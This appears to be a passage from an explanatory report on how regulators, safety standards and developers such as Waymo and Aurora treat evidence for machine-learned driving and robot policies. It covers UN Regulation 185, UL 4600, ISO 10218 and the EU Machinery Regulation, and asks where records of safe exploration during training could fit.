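The two lists together contain 92 different contacts, so about 8 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the bumper and the reviewers miss contacts independently. If both tend to miss slow scrapes at the left rear corner, the true total is higher. The developers should stage some contacts there to check.

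The audit has to include missions on which the bumper recorded nothing, because reviewing only its alarms can reveal false alarms but not missed contacts. It should also use the frozen policy. An audit from early in training, when most contacts were at the front, would have found a miss rate of 10% and would not have shown what the policy would later learn.

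## What do regulators and developers ask for in driving and robotics?

None of the rules or published safety cases described below relies on a record of safe exploration. They mainly cover the finished system, the company that built it and what happens after release. Companies publish only parts of their safety cases, so some may use such a record in the unpublished parts. One European rule, however, limits what a machine may do while it is learning.

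### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems. It covers vehicles that do all the driving under set conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview from shortly before the vote, explains that UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. These countries also recognise each other's approvals. The forum adopted a parallel text for the United States, China and Canada, which belong to a separate agreement. That text has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law.

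Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent member countries formal notice on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month after the vote. The regulation doesn't by itself allow any driverless vehicle onto public roads, because individual countries still issue the approvals (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

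Manufacturers have to provide four main things:

- A safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Auditors check these procedures.
- A safety case, which has to show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
- Tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, along with an assessment of whether the simulator is credible.
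- Monitoring in service, with reports to the authorities about serious events.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle rules, includes a session report in which a chair of the drafting group explains that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom to choose their evidence. They could include an exploration log, but they would have to convince the assessor that it is relevant.

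The draft also left a gap that matters for learned policies. In January 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked for comments on the parallel text in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry, replied that the clause on real-world testing doesn't clearly separate development tests from validation tests. If a car drives 100,000 km on a track while it is learning and 5,000 km after its developers freeze the policy, they could report "105,000 km of real-world testing", although only the last 5,000 km tested the policy on sale.

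The Alliance also objected that nobody can yet measure whether a system matches a "competent and careful" driver. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants strict rules, made much the same complaint. The Alliance wants measurable tests based on driving scenarios, and for manufacturers to keep certifying their own vehicles, as American law allows. Consumer Reports instead wants an independent assessment of each safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It also wants companies to report miles driven along with crashes. An exploration log should likewise report how many recoveries the controller attempted, because 12 failed recoveries mean little to an assessor without that number.

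### When the approved behaviour changes

If a car kept learning after its sale, its policy would soon differ from the one the authority approved. The UN forum adopted guidance on this in 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the guidance recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification.

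Much depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. The size of an update is a poor guide, because small changes at each time step can add up. Developers could instead run the old and new policies through the same scenarios and count each policy's failures, but this would miss any new fault that the scenarios don't trigger.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises two proposals from October 2026 on learned behaviour. Japan asks the forum to consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. It is concerned that people can't easily see why such a system acted as it did, reproduce a failure, or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposes audits of how a company manages its AI, including its data, model development, testing and updates. One stated aim is to avoid requiring a new approval for every model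 update.

Auditors under the Dutch proposal might well want to see an exploration record, because it shows how the developers controlled risk during training. But a company can follow a good process and still produce a bad update, so each new version would need its own tests. Neither proposal is law. The working group's mandate, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sets a January 2029 deadline for the group's final draft amendments.

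### California's miles and Britain's driving standard

California approved new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Applicants must also submit a safety case covering hardware, software and readiness to operate. The state reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

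The required mileage can reveal common faults, but it is far too low to measure rare ones. A car with 100 times the American death rate per mile would still have about a 95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a fatal crash. Evidence about fatal crashes therefore has to come from the safety case.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally on its own. The government is drafting a statement of safety principles to help ministers decide whether a vehicle meets this test. The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), closed on 9 September 2026. It proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which the department considers higher than that of an average driver because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

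The British draft defines this standard through behaviour rather than crash rates. Its themes include vehicle control, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The department argues that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This inference is weaker for a learned policy than for a person. A person who gives way to pedestrians on ten streets will almost certainly recognise one on the eleventh, but a policy that does the same might fail to detect a pedestrian in an unusual coat. Developers therefore still need to look for rare failures after observing careful behaviour.

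Respondents to an earlier consultation suggested that automated vehicles should keep learning and share what they learn across the fleet. The department drafted principles for two other features specific to automated vehicles: staying within the limits of the authorisation and being designed for the territory. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that it also decided against a separate principle on explainability.

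### What UL 4600 expects of machine learning

UL 4600, the safety-case standard from 2020, lists topics that a safety case has to address but sets no pass mark for a vehicle. Developers may leave out some topics with justification. The standard also calls for independent assessment. For machine learning, the topics include the training method, the quality and coverage of the data, how well the system handles variations in its input, and whether changes in learned behaviour after release could compromise safety.

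The expectations about data are easiest to apply to a network that learns from labelled pictures, because its developers can list the pictures. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own data, and the mix changes as the policy changes. Once the warehouse vehicle learns to avoid the loading bay, it collects almost no further data there. Assessors could use an exploration log to find this gap and to check whether any of the early visits to the bay took place on a wet floor.

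UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show whether a claim in the safety case no longer holds. Suppose the developers claim that the warehouse vehicle's recovery controller fails on at most 1 takeover in 200. If it fails twice in its first 50 takeovers in service, they should investigate at once, because a controller that met the claim would fail at least twice in 50 takeovers less than 3% of the time.

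### Robots with a separate safety system

Industrial robot arms come under ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot and the application around it, including fences and scanners. The standard sets a required reliability for each safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. A typical requirement is performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

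Engineers usually show that a control system meets its limit on dangerous failures by calculation, using component failure rates, duplicate channels and automatic self-checks. They have no comparable table of failure rates for a neural network's mistakes. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep the learned policy out of the safety functions. The policy can move the arm while a conventional scanner and safety controller stop it if a person comes too close. The safety case for that hazard then depends on the scanner and the stopping distance, and hardly at all on how safely the policy learned. The policy still matters for hazards that stopping doesn't prevent, such as a dropped load. The warehouse vehicle would come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks,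 but its developers could separate the functions in the same way.

This separation is harder for a robot that has to balance. Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safer, but a humanoid without power may fall on anyone standing nearby. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. To stop safely, such a robot may have to keep balancing or lower itself to the ground under control, and the controller that does this is then part of the safety function.

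Learned recovery controllers are far less reliable than such functions need to be. If the simulated Go1's recovery controller took over once an hour and every fall counted as a dangerous failure, it would fail about 30,000 times as often as performance level d allows. Many falls would hurt nobody, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### An EU rule about the learning phase

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, deals with learning more directly than the other rules. It describes systems that change through machine learning as having "self-evolving behaviour". If such a system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. A robot with a learned policy and a conventional scanner would probably avoid this requirement, because the scanner performs the safety function.

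The phrase is less clear for a frozen policy, which came from machine learning but no longer evolves. A manufacturer could argue that the requirement applies only to systems that keep learning. An assessor could reply that the hazard comes from behaviour nobody wrote down, and that freezing the policy doesn't change that.

The regulation also requires manufacturers' risk assessments to cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended, and to set the limits of its safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during the machine's learning phase. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

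A cost budget would be a weak argument that an agent meets this rule, because the agent can stay within the budget and still leave its permitted space in every episode. Methods that restrict every visited state fit the rule better, but a manufacturer would probably find it easier to enforce the movement limits with a separate safety controller and let the policy explore inside them.

The exploration log could then help check the barrier. If the agent tried to cross the limit 2,000 times during training and the safety controller stopped it every time, the manufacturer would have useful evidence about the controller. A log in which the agent never approached the limit would look safer but provide no such evidence.

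### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo described the structure of its safety case in 2023. It sorts hazards into three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour in traffic, and the operation of the service. A failed sensor belongs to the first layer and a badly judged turn to the second. Waymo later published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether to release new software. They include tests of collision avoidance and a prediction of how often vehicles running it will crash.

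These criteria apply to the version Waymo is about to release and to how the company manages its risks. They don't depend on how many mistakes earlier versions made during training. The publications explain Waymo's reasoning in detail, but an outsider would need the underlying test results to judge whether a release meets the criteria.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, published its safety-case framework in 2021. Its main claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports this with five claims, which it labels proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. "Continuously improving" means that the company finds and fixes safety problems, not that a truck changes its own policy on the motorway.

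In June 2026, Aurora announced that the engineering firm Edge Case had reviewed its safety case. According to Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the review took three months and covered the structure of the case and a representative sample of the evidence. Edge Case compared the documents with UL 4600 and other standards and guidance. It concluded that the safety case was well structured, broadly in line with good industry practice and actively maintained.

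Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings, but Edge Case's review is still less independent than one by a firm without such a tie. Its conclusion is also mainly about the quality of the safety case. A well-structured case can contain a wrong estimate of how often the trucks will crash, and reviewers who check a sample of the evidence may miss the error.

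### What developers disclose about training

Some developers train policies by reinforcement learning, but they differ in what a violation during training means. In 2018, Wayve, a British company, used reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane. The car earned reward for the distance it covered before a safety driver took over. Each takeover ended an episode, so the number of episodes roughly indicates the number of takeovers. With the more efficient of two methods, the car learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road in 11 episodes. The task didn't include traffic or pedestrians, so this count can't be used to judge how the car would handle them.

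Waymo researchers later combined reinforcement learning with imitation of human drivers. They trained in simulation, using recordings from more than 100,000 miles of driving, and reported that the trained policy had 38% fewer failures in the hardest test scenarios than one trained by imitation alone. Boston Dynamics also uses reinforcement learning for part of the walking control of its four-legged robot, Spot. It trains in simulation before testing on real robots.

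For developers like these, most violations during training would happen in a simulator, so they have more reason to publish the finished policy's results and evidence that their simulator is realistic.

### Where exploration evidence could fit

Three kinds of evidence that regulators and standards already ask for come closest to a safe-exploration record.

| Existing kind of evidence | What an exploration record could add | What developers would still have to show |
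|---|---|---|
| Safety of road trials | How often the policy needed help, and whether help came in time | The people and equipment remain reliable as the trial continues |
| Fallback performance | Many recoveries from unusual situations | The shipped system gets into situations of the same kind |
| Monitoring in service | An expected rate of warning signs | The rate also applies to the released policy |

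In road trials, the safety driver is the recovery controller, and can also fail when needed. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The guidance document SAE J3018 covers the selection, training and supervision of safety drivers. A team that wants a policy to explore on public roads has to cover these in its safety case before the first drive.

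Fallback requirements apply after release. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, covers cars that may ask a person to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the person doesn't respond, the car must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. Takeovers during exploration could help show that such a manoeuvre works, under the same conditions as for the warehouse vehicle's recovery controller.

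For monitoring, the European Commission has tested possible warning signs on records of human driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports a score of 0.883 for distance headway, a measure of the gap to the car ahead, and 0.832 for time to collision. The score is the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving.

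A warning sign with a good score can still produce many false alarms when crashes are rare. Suppose the sign appears on 80% of journeys with a crash and 20% of those without, and that one journey in 100,000 ends in a crash. Then 100,000 journeys would produce about 20,000 alarms, and on average fewer than one of these would involve a crash. If alarms rose to 30,000 after an update, the developers should find out why, but they couldn't conclude that crashes had risen by half, because the update may also have changed how often a warning sign leads to a crash.
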